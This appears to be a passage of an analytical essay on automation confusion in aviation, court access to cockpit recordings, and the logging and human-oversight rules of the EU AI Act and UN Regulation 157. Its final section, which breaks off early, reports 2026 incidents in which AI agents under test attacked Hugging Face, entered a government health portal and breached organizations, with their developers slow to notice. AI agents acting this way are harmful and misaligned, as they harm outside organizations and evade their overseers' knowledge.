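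The staff's checks supported that conclusion, but a crew can keep control of an aircraft without understanding the failure. The BEA reported that the airline, Airbus and the authorities all considered the risk reduced because a procedure existed, as long as no aircraft departed far from its path. Crews were not using the procedure, but these organizations had little reason to find this out because the outcomes had been mild. Their technical work did lead to better airspeed probes. Air France fitted the first set on 30 May 2009, the day before flight 447 took off with the old ones.

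### How often automation surprises pilots

*Automation surprise*, de Boer and Hurts's survey of a representative sample of 200 Dutch airline pilots, found that pilots experience an automation surprise about three times a year on average. Fewer than 10% of the cases the paper reviewed led to an undesired aircraft state. If those cases are typical, a pilot gets into such a state through an automation surprise less than once in three years.

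A search of flight data for exceeded limits would therefore probably miss most surprises. The survey misses cases too, because pilots can only report surprises they noticed. Mode confusion can pass without a surprise, so the figure of three a year is a poor measure of how common mode confusion is.

In a 2013 survey by Holder, 61% of pilots reported several problems with the automation in their first six months on their current aircraft type. Only 25% thought their training had prepared them adequately (cited in van Leeuwen, Landman and colleagues, 2024, *Using problem-based exploratory training to improve pilot understanding of autopilot functions*).

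The figures from reviews of accidents and incidents are much more alarming. Van Leeuwen and colleagues also cite the Flight Deck Automation Working Group, which found that inadequate knowledge of automatic flight systems contributed to over 40% of accidents and 30% of serious mishaps in its review of 2001 to 2007. Another team found that confusion about automation, or lack of awareness of it, contributed to 14 of 18 loss-of-control accidents. These figures are compatible with the Dutch survey because accidents are so rare that automation surprises may contribute to a large share of them even if nearly all surprises end harmlessly.

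Surveys that define surprise more broadly are hard to compare with these. In *Startle and surprise in helicopter operations*, 96% of 234 helicopter pilots had experienced an impactful startle or surprise, but the events included disorientation and tail rotor trouble. *Recovery from startle and surprise* (Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues, 2025) surveyed airline pilots about their in-service use of a method for managing startle and surprise, rather than how often automation causes them.

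### Patterns that might reveal confusion

To find confusion on flights that stay within normal limits, an airline has to look at how pilots use the automation. Three patterns are plausible signs of confusion, but each also has ordinary causes.

| Pattern | How confusion could cause it | Innocent causes |
|---|---|---|
| The autopilot changes mode and then changes back within seconds | A pilot selects a mode, sees the aircraft do something unexpected and cancels it | A controller changes a clearance, or the pilot corrects a slip at once |
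| The autopilot disconnects and the pilot moves the controls the opposite way | The autopilot was following a target the pilot did not intend | A collision warning calls for the opposite manoeuvre, or the autopilot is faulty |
| A pilot selects the same mode several times | He thinks the selection failed, or does not know what the mode needs before it can engage | The button is worn, or the aircraft has not yet picked up the radio beam |

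Analysts can make each search more selective by filtering out events that probably have innocent explanations. If the selected altitude changed just before a mode reversal, a new clearance probably explains the reversal. Analysts also need to separate automatic disconnections from those a pilot commanded, because on the thirteen airspeed flights the disconnection was evidence of a sensor problem but not of how well the crew understood the automation. There are fewer innocent reasons for a pilot to push on the control wheel while the autopilot trims the other way. A search for that combination would probably have found the three trim incidents that preceded Nagoya.

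Repeated attempts to select a mode are harder to find. Many recorders store the resulting mode but not the button press, so an unsuccessful attempt may not be recorded.

All three searches would have missed the Strasbourg descent, in which the autopilot stayed on and the crew did not switch between the two pairs of modes. The threshold in ARGUS's template would also miss some repeats of that mistake. For example, a crew descending at 3,300 feet per minute over flat ground could notice the mistake at 1,500 feet and level off without triggering the threshold.

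Searches for one known problem are more promising. The UK CAA suggests that airlines add their own events for particular problem areas. An airline that flies the Boeing 777 could search its approaches for cases where the autothrottle was in HOLD, the engines were at idle and the speed was falling below the selected value. Asiana could have done this before its accident, because its ground instructor had already encountered the problem on one of his own approaches. But an airline can only write such a search once somebody has recognized the problem and told the people who analyse the data.

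General searches also produce many false alarms because few flights involve confusion. Suppose 1% of flights include an automation surprise, roughly the rate for a pilot who flies 300 times a year and reports a surprise on three of those flights. If an algorithm flagged 80% of the flights with a surprise and 5% of the others, then in 10,000 flights it would correctly flag 80 and wrongly flag 495, so only 14% of its alerts would be genuine. Cutting the false alarm rate to 1% would raise that share to 45%. These performance figures are invented, but they show why analysts should ask the crew what happened before drawing conclusions from an alert.

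### Joining the data to crews' reports

Crews' reports supply some of what the data lacks, but crews don't report everything. After the accident, Air France searched its recorded data and found six more airspeed failures that no captain had described in a safety report. In the maintenance logs for those flights, the captains recorded only some of the typical symptoms or none. The captains' nine safety reports therefore covered at most 60% of the airline's known events.

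A confused crew may also report the wrong problem. The two crews who blamed the angle-of-attack readings could easily have filed reports that a search for "airspeed" would miss. A search of the flight data for sudden drops in speed could still find those flights. The captain of Lion Air 043 told the engineer about several alerts but not the stick shaker, which the flight data recorder had logged.

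Crew reports can help explain why crews acted as they did, whereas monitoring data, as the UK CAA acknowledges, "only tells you what happened". On the airspeed flights, the data showed that crews had left the flight directors on, but not whether they had forgotten the procedure, rejected it or never thought of it. Using statements from crews in similar events, the BEA identified the word "doubtful" in the procedure's French title as one possible reason. A better title might help crews influenced by that word, but it would do little to help a crew that had blamed another sensor.

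Pilots' reports can also expose faults in the monitoring. If a pilot clearly describes an event that the software did not flag, the algorithm or the data may be wrong.

The UK CAA suggests using traces and animations in some debriefs, and these can help a pilot remember the order of events. But a pilot who has seen the active mode on a screen may find it hard to recall what he believed during the flight. The intermediary would do better to ask first what the pilot expected the aircraft to do and when its behaviour stopped making sense, and to show the data afterwards. *Models of Automation surprise* gives some support for this approach, because in its field study, a model of surprise based on how people make sense of a situation, together with others and their equipment, fitted pilots' experiences well.

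The answers can also change what an airline teaches. If crews know a procedure but don't understand the automation, practising the procedure again may not help much. Van Leeuwen and colleagues trained 45 private and commercial pilots without airliner qualifications to deal with autopilot and sensor failures in a simulated light aircraft. One group worked out each failure with hints, another did so without hints, and a third learned the solution beforehand. In later tests, the group given hints was significantly more likely than the others to diagnose failures correctly. The tests came soon after the training, so they don't show whether the benefit would last for years.

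Finding confusion this way depends on pilots speaking openly. Air France's 1974 agreement with its pilots' representatives restricts when the airline can identify a crew and forbids it to use flight data to monitor individual performance. These limits make it harder to follow one pilot's mistakes over time, but pilots who expect punishment have a good reason not to admit that they misunderstood an automation mode.

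## Protecting recordings from courts and publication

Pilots have no choice about whether the cockpit voice recorder runs, although they can choose whether to tell their airline that an autopilot mode confused them. They have accepted the recorder as part of a bargain in which investigators may listen to what crews say at work and the law restricts what employers, prosecutors, litigants and journalists can do with the recording. In the United States, for example, the FAA does not use voice recordings to fine pilots or take action against their licences.

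The protection is meant to safeguard pilots' privacy and to promote safety by letting crews talk freely in the cockpit, according to the Supreme Court of Canada's *Canada (Transportation Safety Board) v. Carroll‑Byrne* (2022). A recording may hold hours of private conversation and, after a fatal crash, the pilots' last words. But it may also be the best evidence of why passengers died, so the international rules let a judge or another authority release it if the reasons are strong enough.

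### How judges decide

ICAO's Annex 13 sets a balancing test for releasing voice recordings, cockpit images and witness statements. A country may release them for purposes other than the investigation only if its designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to that investigation or future ones. Before releasing a record for a court case, the authority must also be satisfied that an important fact can't be established without it. The country must keep the audio and images from the public.

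Article 14 of EU Regulation 996/2010 has nearly the same test, and adds that the authority may release only the data strictly necessary for the purpose. The article is less strict about flight data than about speech. Airlines may use flight data recordings for maintenance and airworthiness, and other people may receive them if nobody can identify the crew or if secure procedures are in place. This is reasonable, since control positions reveal less about a person than conversation does, but it makes records of the automation's actions easier to obtain than evidence of the pilots' thinking.

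In the United States, the NTSB publishes a transcript of the parts of a voice recording that bear on the accident, but never the audio. People suing over a crash can get more only if a judge listens to the recording privately and decides that they can't have a fair trial with the published transcript alone. The judge must then forbid them to share what they receive. The law also bars the use of the NTSB's conclusions in lawsuits for damages. After Asiana 214, a passenger's lawyer could have cited an investigator's factual report, but not the NTSB's statement of probable cause.

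All these tests require a judge to weigh one person's clear need for evidence against a slight change in how thousands of other pilots will talk, which nobody can observe during the case. A judge who considers each request separately may find every release harmless, even if many releases together would make crews cautious about what they say. Requiring that the recording be necessary helps by keeping releases rare.

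### Shoreham and Halifax

On 22 August 2015, a Hawker Hunter, a 1950s jet fighter, crashed onto a road during an air show at Shoreham in southern England and killed 11 people. The pilot survived. Sussex Police were investigating possible manslaughter and asked the High Court for material held by Britain's accident investigators. They wanted the pilot's statements to the investigators, the results of tests done for the investigation, and film from cameras in the cockpit.

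In *Chief Constable of Sussex Police v Secretary of State for Transport* (2016), the court released only the film. The judges thought that giving the police the pilot's statements would deter future witnesses from being frank with investigators, and would be unfair because accident investigators can compel a witness to answer and the police cannot. The cameras were there for private viewing and no safety rule required them, so releasing the film did little damage to the bargain over compulsory recorders. A jury acquitted the pilot in 2019.

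The Canadian case concerned a compulsory recorder. WeirFoulds' *Transportation Notes* describes how Air Canada flight 624 cut through power lines and hit snow-covered ground short of the runway at Halifax just after midnight on 29 March 2015. Passengers sued the airline, its pilots, Airbus, the airport and others for negligence. Airbus asked for the voice recording because the pilots' testimony had left gaps in the account of the landing. The Transportation Safety Board (TSB), Canada's accident investigator, had the only copy and refused to release it. Air Canada and its pilots supported the refusal.

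Canadian law presumes that the recording stays secret. Anyone who wants it must show that it is relevant, would carry weight as evidence and contains information that isn't available elsewhere. The judge then weighs its importance to a fair trial against the effect of release on privacy and safety. The judge should also consider substitutes, such as refreshing the pilots' memories with the TSB's report.

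One of the defendants gave the judge a chart that compared what the captain and first officer couldn't remember with passages from the TSB's report. The TSB showed that other evidence could fill some of the gaps. After listening to the recording in private, the judge decided that only the recording could fill others, which were central to determining the accident's cause. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld his decision by seven votes to two. The order limited the recording to the litigants and their experts, consultants, insurers and lawyers, according to the Commercial Litigation Blog.

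The two dissenting judges objected that the judge had called the recording necessary without naming the questions that only it could answer. This objection is serious, because no one can check a finding of necessity unless the judge names those questions. The dissenters also thought he had given weight to an irrelevant point, the power of class actions to change companies' behaviour. They would have sent the request to a different judge.

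The British and Canadian judges balanced similar interests but reached different results, largely because one case concerned a witness's answers and the other a cockpit voice recording. A witness who expects the police to read his answers can say less, or try to say nothing, while a voice recorder runs whatever the crew think of it. The police can also question a witness themselves, but questioning the Halifax pilots again could not have recovered the details missing from their memories. The Asiana pilots had a similar gap in their memories.

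Crews can still become more guarded in the cockpit. The Canadian judge thought they would not, because pilots are professionals and other countries already release recordings, according to the law firm AHBL's *SCC hears case on production of on board CVR following TSB investigation*. He also thought release would intrude little on privacy, because the key parts of the recording came from a phase of flight in which crews should discuss only operational matters.

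Professionalism is a good reason to expect pilots to keep making the callouts their procedures require, but a weaker reason to expect them to keep voicing doubts, which are often more useful to investigators. No procedure required the captain at Nagoya to ask, "What's the matter with this?" Comparing recordings of ordinary flights from before and after a ruling like the Canadian one might show whether crews had become quieter, but the protections on recordings also make it hard for researchers to listen to them.

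### The Air France 447 prosecution

In France, magistrates can investigate a crash at the same time as the BEA, using their own experts. The magistrates investigating the Air France 447 crash dropped the case in 2019, but an appeal court sent Air France and Airbus to trial for involuntary manslaughter. In October 2022, the trial judges played the voice recording to the parties but excluded the press and public. A French author had already printed parts of the transcript in a book in 2011, before the BEA had finished its investigation, and the BEA condemned this as a breach of Article 14.

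The court acquitted both companies in 2023. It found that they had made mistakes, but that the evidence did not prove these mistakes caused the crash. On 21 May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal reversed the acquittals and fined each company €225,000, the maximum, according to *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026), an AFP report in The Standard. Prosecutors had asked the first court to drop the charges, but then appealed against the acquittals.

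The convictions may not be final. CNA's *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Atlantic crash* (2026) reports that Airbus said it would appeal to France's highest court, which will consider questions of law rather than what happened in the cockpit. DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026) reports that both companies intended to appeal, although AFP had no immediate reaction from Air France.

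The evidence about the flight supported arguments on both sides. The companies blamed pilot error, and the BEA had found that the crew's control inputs caused the stall. Prosecutors focused on the companies' conduct before the flight, including poor training and a failure to follow up earlier incidents. The presiding judge on appeal, Sylvie Madec, said that the lower court had overlooked "the existence of the causal chain within which the pilots' actions occurred". She treated the pilots' mistakes as partly a result of the companies' failures. The lower court had also found the companies at fault, so the two judgments differed more over causation than over what happened in the cockpit.

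A safety report is poor proof of causation in a criminal court, because investigators work to a different standard. The commission on Air Inter 148 resolved doubt in favour of safety, whereas a criminal court should resolve it in favour of the accused. A contributing factor in an accident report may be a plausible influence that regulators can easily remove, and a judge who reads it as an established cause gives it more certainty than the investigators did. Experts in the separate French inquiry can address the legal question directly, though that route took 17 years from crash to conviction.

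The prosecution could also affect incident reporting. Air France knew about previous airspeed failures largely from its captains' reports. A conviction for failing to act on such warnings threatens the airline more than the pilot who wrote the report, so it shouldn't make pilots much less willing to report. It may, however, make managers more careful about what they write in risk assessments. An airline that stopped collecting reports could still be prosecuted, because ignorance of a known type of failure could also look negligent.

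### Air India 171: one exchange in the cockpit

Air India flight 171, a Boeing 787 bound for London, crashed seconds after taking off from Ahmedabad on 12 June 2025. The crash killed 241 of the 242 people on board, including both pilots, and 19 people on the ground. A month later, India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB) published a preliminary report. It gave the times of the engines' fuel switch movements to the second, but only paraphrased what the pilots had said about them.

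The aircraft lifted off at 13:38:39 local time, according to Republic World's *One Year On, Final Answers Elusive* (2026). Three seconds later, the fuel switches for both engines went from "run" to "cutoff", one after the other within a second, and the engines lost fuel. The switch for engine 1 went back to "run" at 13:38:52, and the switch for engine 2 did so four seconds later. Engine 1 had begun to recover, but the aircraft was too low, and the recording ended at 13:39:11.

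The AAIB wrote that one pilot "is heard asking the other why did he cut off" and that the other replied that he hadn't, as quoted in OrissaPOST's *Significant progress in AI171 crash probe; final report to follow full investigation*. It paraphrased the exchange without identifying the speakers or describing their tone. The question suggests that one pilot believed the other had moved the switches, but it doesn't show whether he saw this happen or inferred it from the switch positions or the failing engines. The pilot who denied it may have been telling the truth, may have moved the switches without realizing it, or may have been lying.

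Within days, the Wall Street Journal reported US officials' early assessment that the recording pointed to the captain. The head of the NTSB called media reports about the crash premature and speculative. NDTV Profit's *Air India Crash Probe Nears End, Centre Tells Supreme Court* (2026) reports that the captain's father has accused AAIB officials of implying, on a visit to his home, that his son had cut off the fuel. No published finding establishes which pilot, if either, moved the switches, or that anyone did so on purpose.

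The father, along with a law student and a campaign group, asked India's Supreme Court for an independent investigation. *AI 171 crash anniversary* (Financial Express, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the court gave the AAIB three weeks to submit its final report, and in April it dismissed a separate request for the technical data behind the preliminary report. The AAIB missed the three-week deadline. In July, the government promised the court a draft in a sealed cover by early October. *Air India Crash* (Jain, 2026) reports that the judges also called on the government to let the Federation of Indian Pilots submit relevant material to the investigators.

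On 18 November, government lawyers said the investigation was nearly complete and asked for another two or three weeks. The federation was still pressing its own evidence on 30 November, when it asked the AAIB to examine an electrical failure the aircraft had suffered in January 2022. It did not claim that the failure had caused the crash, according to Business Standard's *Ahmedabad plane crash*. The final report had not been published by then, and Eastern Eye's *Pilots' body says Air India crash jet suffered electrical failure in 2022* (2026) says no date had been set.

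The AAIB told the Supreme Court that there was an "absolute statutory prohibition" on giving cockpit recordings to any outside committee or the public (quoted in The Pioneer, *Final report of AAIB in Ahmedabad plane crash to be filed*, 2026). Annex 13 also says that countries must not publish the audio, but it is less strict about outside committees because it lets a designated authority weigh the reasons for disclosure. A judge or a small group of experts could hear the recording in private without anyone broadcasting it.

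The AAIB had good reason not to publish a full transcript within a month. Naming the speakers would have accused one of two dead men before engineers had finished examining the aircraft. That examination mattered because the flight data recorder shows that a cutoff signal occurred, while the engine controllers' memory may help show whether it came from someone moving the switches. But the paraphrase was a poor compromise, because it told the public that one pilot had suspected the other without giving anyone the means to test that suspicion. The American practice of publishing the transcript with most of the factual reports is better, because readers can compare the words with the technical evidence.

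Secrecy rules meant to protect pilots now also prevent the captain's family from checking leaks about him against the recording, an effect the rules' supporters probably did not intend.

### Cameras in the cockpit

The NTSB recommended in 2000 that airliners carry a crash-protected cockpit camera, and it called for cameras again in 2015. The BEA asked for one after Air France 447. Video would have helped investigators in most of the accidents in the earlier sections. It could have shown the number in the window at Strasbourg, who engaged the autopilots at Nagoya (if the camera worked in the dark), and when the Ethiopian crew moved the cutout switches. On Air India 171, it might have shown whether someone moved the fuel switches by hand, and who did it.

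Pilots' unions have resisted cockpit cameras. The Air Line Pilots Association, the largest in North America, argues that existing recorders already give investigators enough information, and that airlines would do more good by spending the money on recording more and better data. The international federation of pilots' unions doubts that anyone could keep the images confidential, because the media would pay well for them. Pilots also worry that employers would use cameras to watch them, and that viewers would read too much into a gesture.

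The claim that existing recorders are enough is hard to accept, because investigators of the Strasbourg crash could not say which button the crew had pressed. Recording more data could replace some of what a camera would capture, such as selected values and button presses, but it would not show who pressed the buttons.

The confidentiality objection is much stronger. Somebody leaked the Air France 447 transcript while the safety investigation was still under way, and accounts of the Air India recording reached a newspaper within weeks. Video of a crew's last minutes would cause more distress than either, and no court order could withdraw it once it was online. American law and Annex 13 give cockpit images the same protection as voice recordings, but these leaks show that legal protection doesn't always prevent disclosure.

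A narrower camera view would answer part of the objection. ICAO's guidance allows designers to leave out the heads and shoulders of seated pilots, and investigators mostly need to see the instruments, switches and hands. Leaving out heads and shoulders would remove the pictures that are most distressing and most valuable to the media. It would also remove facial expressions and the direction of a pilot's head, but these are unreliable evidence of belief, as the eye-tracking experiments showed for gaze. Even footage of a pilot moving a switch may not show whether the act was deliberate or an absent-minded slip.

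### Candour and the claims of victims

Investigators argue for secrecy because what witnesses tell them benefits future passengers. Victims have a different claim, because they have already been harmed and a safety investigation is not meant to compensate them or decide who was at fault. Daniele Lamy, who lost her son on Air France 447 and leads the families' association, welcomed the conviction as the first to put safety above economic considerations at multinational aerospace companies. If investigators could use all the evidence and courts could use none of it, such families would have to accept conclusions they could not test.

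Victims also have an interest in the causes investigators look for. A lawsuit that considers only a pilot's error may leave a confusing display in service, and a manufacturer that can blame the pilot has less reason to fix it. At Halifax, the manufacturer wanted the recording and the pilots opposed its release. In India, a pilot's father is asking for more scrutiny of the official investigation. Disclosure can therefore hurt or help pilots, depending on what the recording contains.

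The case for secrecy is strongest for interviews and confidential reports, which depend on people volunteering what they believed. If pilots expected prosecutors to use an admission such as the Asiana trainee's against them, many would say less on a lawyer's advice. Prosecutors can usually build a case from other evidence, but investigators have few other ways to learn what a person thought. The same would apply to interviews with people who operate AI systems.

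Voice recordings justify a less strict rule. A court should be able to hear one when it has identified a question that it cannot answer with other evidence, but it should listen in private and limit who receives copies. Pilots would speak somewhat less freely under this rule, but publication would probably inhibit them more, because their families and colleagues could hear a broadcast. The rule would also give a pilot's relatives a way to challenge an accusation that came from a leak.

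## What the law requires AI systems and automated cars to record

The disputes over cockpit recordings arose because the law requires airlines to carry recorders. The European Union's AI Act will require automatic logs from AI systems it classes as high-risk, and UN rules already require a recorder in cars that can drive themselves on motorways. Under the Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system are also supposed to understand it and avoid relying on it too much, but the required logs would provide little evidence of whether they had done so.

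### Which AI systems, and from when

The Act classes AI systems as high-risk mainly by their use. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. Annex I covers AI in products that already have to meet EU safety laws, such as medical devices. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites the European Commission's estimate that 5 to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. An AI agent that writes software is not high-risk merely because its behaviour is hard to predict. The Act leaves cars to their own approval rules.

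No company has to comply with the logging and oversight duties yet. They were due to apply to Annex III uses from 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the AI Omnibus postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, and these sections contain all the articles discussed here.

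### What the logs must contain

The Act divides responsibilities between the provider, which develops a system and markets it under its own name, and the deployer, the organization that uses it. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These events must be relevant to identifying risks or substantial changes, to the provider's monitoring after sale, or to the deployer's monitoring during use.

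Article 12 lists no particular measurements for most systems, whereas the US rule on flight data recorders lists 91. The provider therefore has to work out what will be relevant before anything has gone wrong. This is difficult. For example, the recorders on the A320 that crashed near Strasbourg stored far more than the law required, but did not record which pair of autopilot modes was active.

Article 13 requires the instructions that come with the system to describe its capabilities and limits, the arrangements for human oversight and, where relevant, how the deployer can collect, store and interpret the logs.

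Providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law, such as a data protection law, provides otherwise. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) summarizes the rule for providers, which is in Article 19, and the European Commission's *Article 26* gives the rule for deployers. Six months is far longer than the 25 hours of flight data that an American airline must keep, but harm from an AI system can also take longer to appear. A rejected job applicant might learn only after a year that the system had treated a whole group unfairly, and by then the logs might no longer exist.

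The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, in which a system compares people's faces or other features, usually from a distance, with a database. Logs from these systems must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. Normally, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it.

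A record of who did what can be valuable. Investigators of the Nagoya crash never established which pilot had engaged the autopilots. But a verifier's name does not show how carefully that person compared the two faces. The minimum list also covers only input that led to a match, so if the system failed to recognize a wanted person, investigators might have no image to examine.

The list may also be weakest for police and border authorities. EU or national law can waive the double check as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, and the duty to log the verifiers refers back to that check. Police who search for a face in existing footage must still document each use in the case file, but the Act does not require them to record how an officer judged the match.

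Even recording who oversees an AI system can take extra work. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that installed a tool to trace the workings of its AI system. One engineer said that customers' descriptions of errors had often been incomplete, but the team could now "trace exactly what happened". However, the tool identified only the client organization, not the person overseeing the system. To fix this, the company would have had to change its login and logging systems, and might have run into data privacy problems.

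### Whether the logs would show understanding

According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must enable the people overseeing an AI system, as far as is appropriate, to understand its capacities and limits, monitor it, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Under Article 26, the deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

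Suppose an AI system recommends which job applicants to reject, and a recruiter has to approve each rejection. A good log might contain the application, the system's recommendation, the recruiter's decision and the time. If she approved 60 rejections in five minutes, she probably didn't read the applications. But if she took five minutes over each one, the log would not show whether she was reading the application, looking only at the recommendation or talking to a colleague. The times are better evidence of inattention than of attention. The eye-tracking experiment with 747 pilots suggests that even proof that she looked at the recommendation would not show that she understood it.

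Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could examine such time stamps for signs of inattention. They also point out that a single decision is rarely enough to demonstrate automation bias. If 5% of the system's recommendations are mistaken and the mistakes are independent, the chance that *n* recommendations include at least one mistake is:

1 − 0.95ⁿ

Each recommendation has a 5% chance of being bad, so a recruiter who approves 100 in a row has about a 99% chance of approving at least one bad one. Approving a bad one doesn't prove that she relied too much on the system, because a careful recruiter working alone might have made the same mistake.

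It can also be unclear which recommendations were mistaken. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a provider that treats a shortlist as unfair if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the best group's. If the system selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the shortlist fails the test. One more woman would have made the rates equal. As at Strasbourg, the same action has two possible explanations. A recruiter who accepts this shortlist may have missed the problem, or she may have noticed it and judged the difference too small to matter.

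Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider does not meet the duty just by warning overseers about automation bias, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. A provider could object that it can't control how tired or overworked overseers are, but Laux and Ruschemeier have the better argument, since a warning that nobody absorbs does not make oversight effective. However, an authority that adopted their reading would need evidence about people's attention, which the logging articles don't require anyone to collect.

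*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty without showing that effective oversight was possible. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* similarly says that current logs mainly record inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors, while many serious failures arise from confusion over who is responsible for what and from how people exercise oversight.

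Other documents would have to supply the missing information, as training records and rosters do after an air accident. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* advises companies that they need to show who reviews the system, what triggers an intervention and what happens when the system behaves abnormally, and that an organizational chart is not enough. These records would show whether a company had set up oversight properly, but would be weaker evidence of what the overseer thought at the time.

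### Two unfinished standards

Companies will probably look to technical standards for the detail that Article 12 leaves out. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes the two main drafts: ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging, and prEN 18229-1, a European standard that connects the technical work to the Act. Once the EU cites the European standard in its Official Journal, providers that follow it can be presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements.

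Neither standard was final in June 2026. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still listed the international one as a final draft in September. The European one went out for comment in May, with publication planned for 30 May 2027, about six months before the first deadline. To speed up work on AI standards, the European standards bodies decided to skip the formal vote if the comment stage went well and to deal with comments in the next edition, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If they do this for the logging standard, anyone who asks for fuller records of human oversight may have to wait for the second edition.

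The European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, is mainly about the machine. It defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct how a system was functioning, so that an authority or the provider can check that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A system could pass both checks even if its overseer completely misunderstood it. If a hazard could cause irreversible harm, the draft would require the logs to cover the period until someone can identify the harm and trace its source.

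The international draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), covers people's actions more fully. It lists users' overrides, notes added by hand, and communication between users and the system as possible contents of logs. Typed instructions might be the nearest thing to a cockpit voice recording. An operator who tells an AI agent to change only the test files has stated what he expects it to do, and investigators could compare this with what it did. But an operator who types nothing leaves no such evidence.

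The draft also has a category for logging triggered by human oversight, which VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) describes as interventions by users or operators. A log of interventions would show when an overseer stopped the system, but not whether an overseer who did nothing had decided that no action was needed or had never noticed the problem. The European draft partly solves this, because its definition of an event includes an expected change that doesn't happen. A provider could log a missing response to an alert, but only if someone had specified in advance that a response was due.

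### The recorder in an automated car

UN Regulation 157, which dates from 2021, covers cars with Level 3 automation, which drive themselves under limited conditions but require the driver to take over when prompted. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* calls the regulation the first global one for approving automated driving systems. Each car must carry a data storage system for automated driving, which logs when the automation was activated, when it prompted the driver to take over and when the driver did so.

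This log mainly records handovers between driver and machine. According to a meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs, a UN working group agreed that the recorder's primary purpose was to monitor safety and identify when the automated system was in control, and that questions of liability were secondary. The recorded times of the takeover request and the takeover also show how long the driver took to respond. A driver who took over after four seconds had evidently noticed something by then, but may not have understood why the system was handing over.

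The log could also provide evidence of mode confusion. If the system had handed back control and the driver then made no attempt to steer, he may have thought the car was still driving itself, or he may have fallen asleep. *IWG on EDRs/DSSAD* (Doherty, 2021) lists a record that identifies the status of both the system and the driver among the working group's aims. Investigators could use this record to establish whether the driver was in charge of the car, but it would not show whether he knew he was in charge.

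They may also have trouble getting the data. OICA, the carmakers' association, complained in *National/Regional DSSAD requirements and need for harmonization* (2022) that Regulation 157 had no common rules on access and retrieval, and that some countries wanted extra data such as location. According to Chen and Hynd's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (2025), a broader UN regulation on automated driving is due to follow. The guidance for its recorder, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, adds data that would cover the car more than its driver: departures from the conditions the system was designed for, and detailed motion and sensor data around a collision.

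### The Mountain View crash

Even detailed vehicle data can leave questions unanswered, as a crash in California shows. On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X in Mountain View drifted out of its lane where a motorway divided and hit a crash barrier at about 71 mph. The driver died. Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, was controlling the steering and speed. The driver had to supervise it at all times, so a rule like Regulation 157 would not have applied.

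The NTSB used the car's data to reconstruct the last minutes before the crash. Autopilot had been on for almost 19 minutes. The car began to steer left about seven seconds before the crash and sped up during the last three seconds. The driver neither braked nor steered away. The car had detected his hands on the wheel for 34 seconds of the final minute, but not during the last six seconds. Its last warning to hold the wheel had come more than 15 minutes before the crash.

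This data showed what the system did and that the driver had not responded. But the car detected hands by measuring force on the steering wheel, so it could miss a light grip, and it could not detect whether he was watching the road. His phone records supplied some of the missing evidence by showing that a game was active during the drive, but they did not show whether he was holding the phone or how closely he was following the game when the car crashed.

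The best evidence of what the driver knew came from his family. He had told them that Autopilot had previously steered towards the same barrier, which makes his failure to react harder to explain. He may have thought that Tesla had fixed the fault, not noticed that he was approaching the same place, or been too absorbed in the game to think about Autopilot. The Asiana trainee had reportedly also been warned about his autothrottle.

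The NTSB attributed the driver's lack of response to distraction, probably by the game, and overreliance on Autopilot. The phone records directly support distraction. Overreliance is a reasonable inference from his behaviour, but it suggests that he trusted the car to cope, and the vehicle data would look the same if he had stopped thinking about the road. A recorder that met Regulation 157 would not have settled this either, because it would have logged that the system was on, that it made no request to take over and that the driver did not take over, all of which fit both explanations.

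### The three sets of rules compared

The table compares the three sets of rules on the five questions investigators have to answer about an accident. Aircraft rules cover the questions about people better, mainly because they require a voice recording as well as a data recording. Neither Regulation 157 nor the AI Act requires a record of what people say.

| Question | Airliners: flight data and voice recorders | Automated cars: Regulation 157 | High-risk AI: the AI Act |
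|---|---|---|---|
| What did the system do? | Detailed record of modes, settings and movements | When it was on and when it asked for a takeover | Events the provider considers relevant, with a fixed minimum for remote biometric identification |
| What did it display? | Active modes and display format, but no image of the screen | The takeover request, but not the whole display | No specific requirement, though logs may include the output |
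| What did the person notice? | Callouts and control movements give evidence | A takeover after a request gives evidence | No specific requirement; biometric logs name the verifiers |
| What did the person believe? | Only what someone said aloud | No record | No record |
| Why did the person act that way? | Conversation may help, but investigators need other evidence | No record | No record in the logs; instructions and training records may help |

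## AI agent incidents of 2026: when the people in charge found out

Some AI developers already keep fuller records than these rules would require. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. OpenAI had stored the agents' actions and the reasoning they wrote as they worked, but the company took nine days to learn that its own agents were the attackers.

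The delay may have been longer in two other incidents. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health portal, and Anthropic models breached three organizations during tests.

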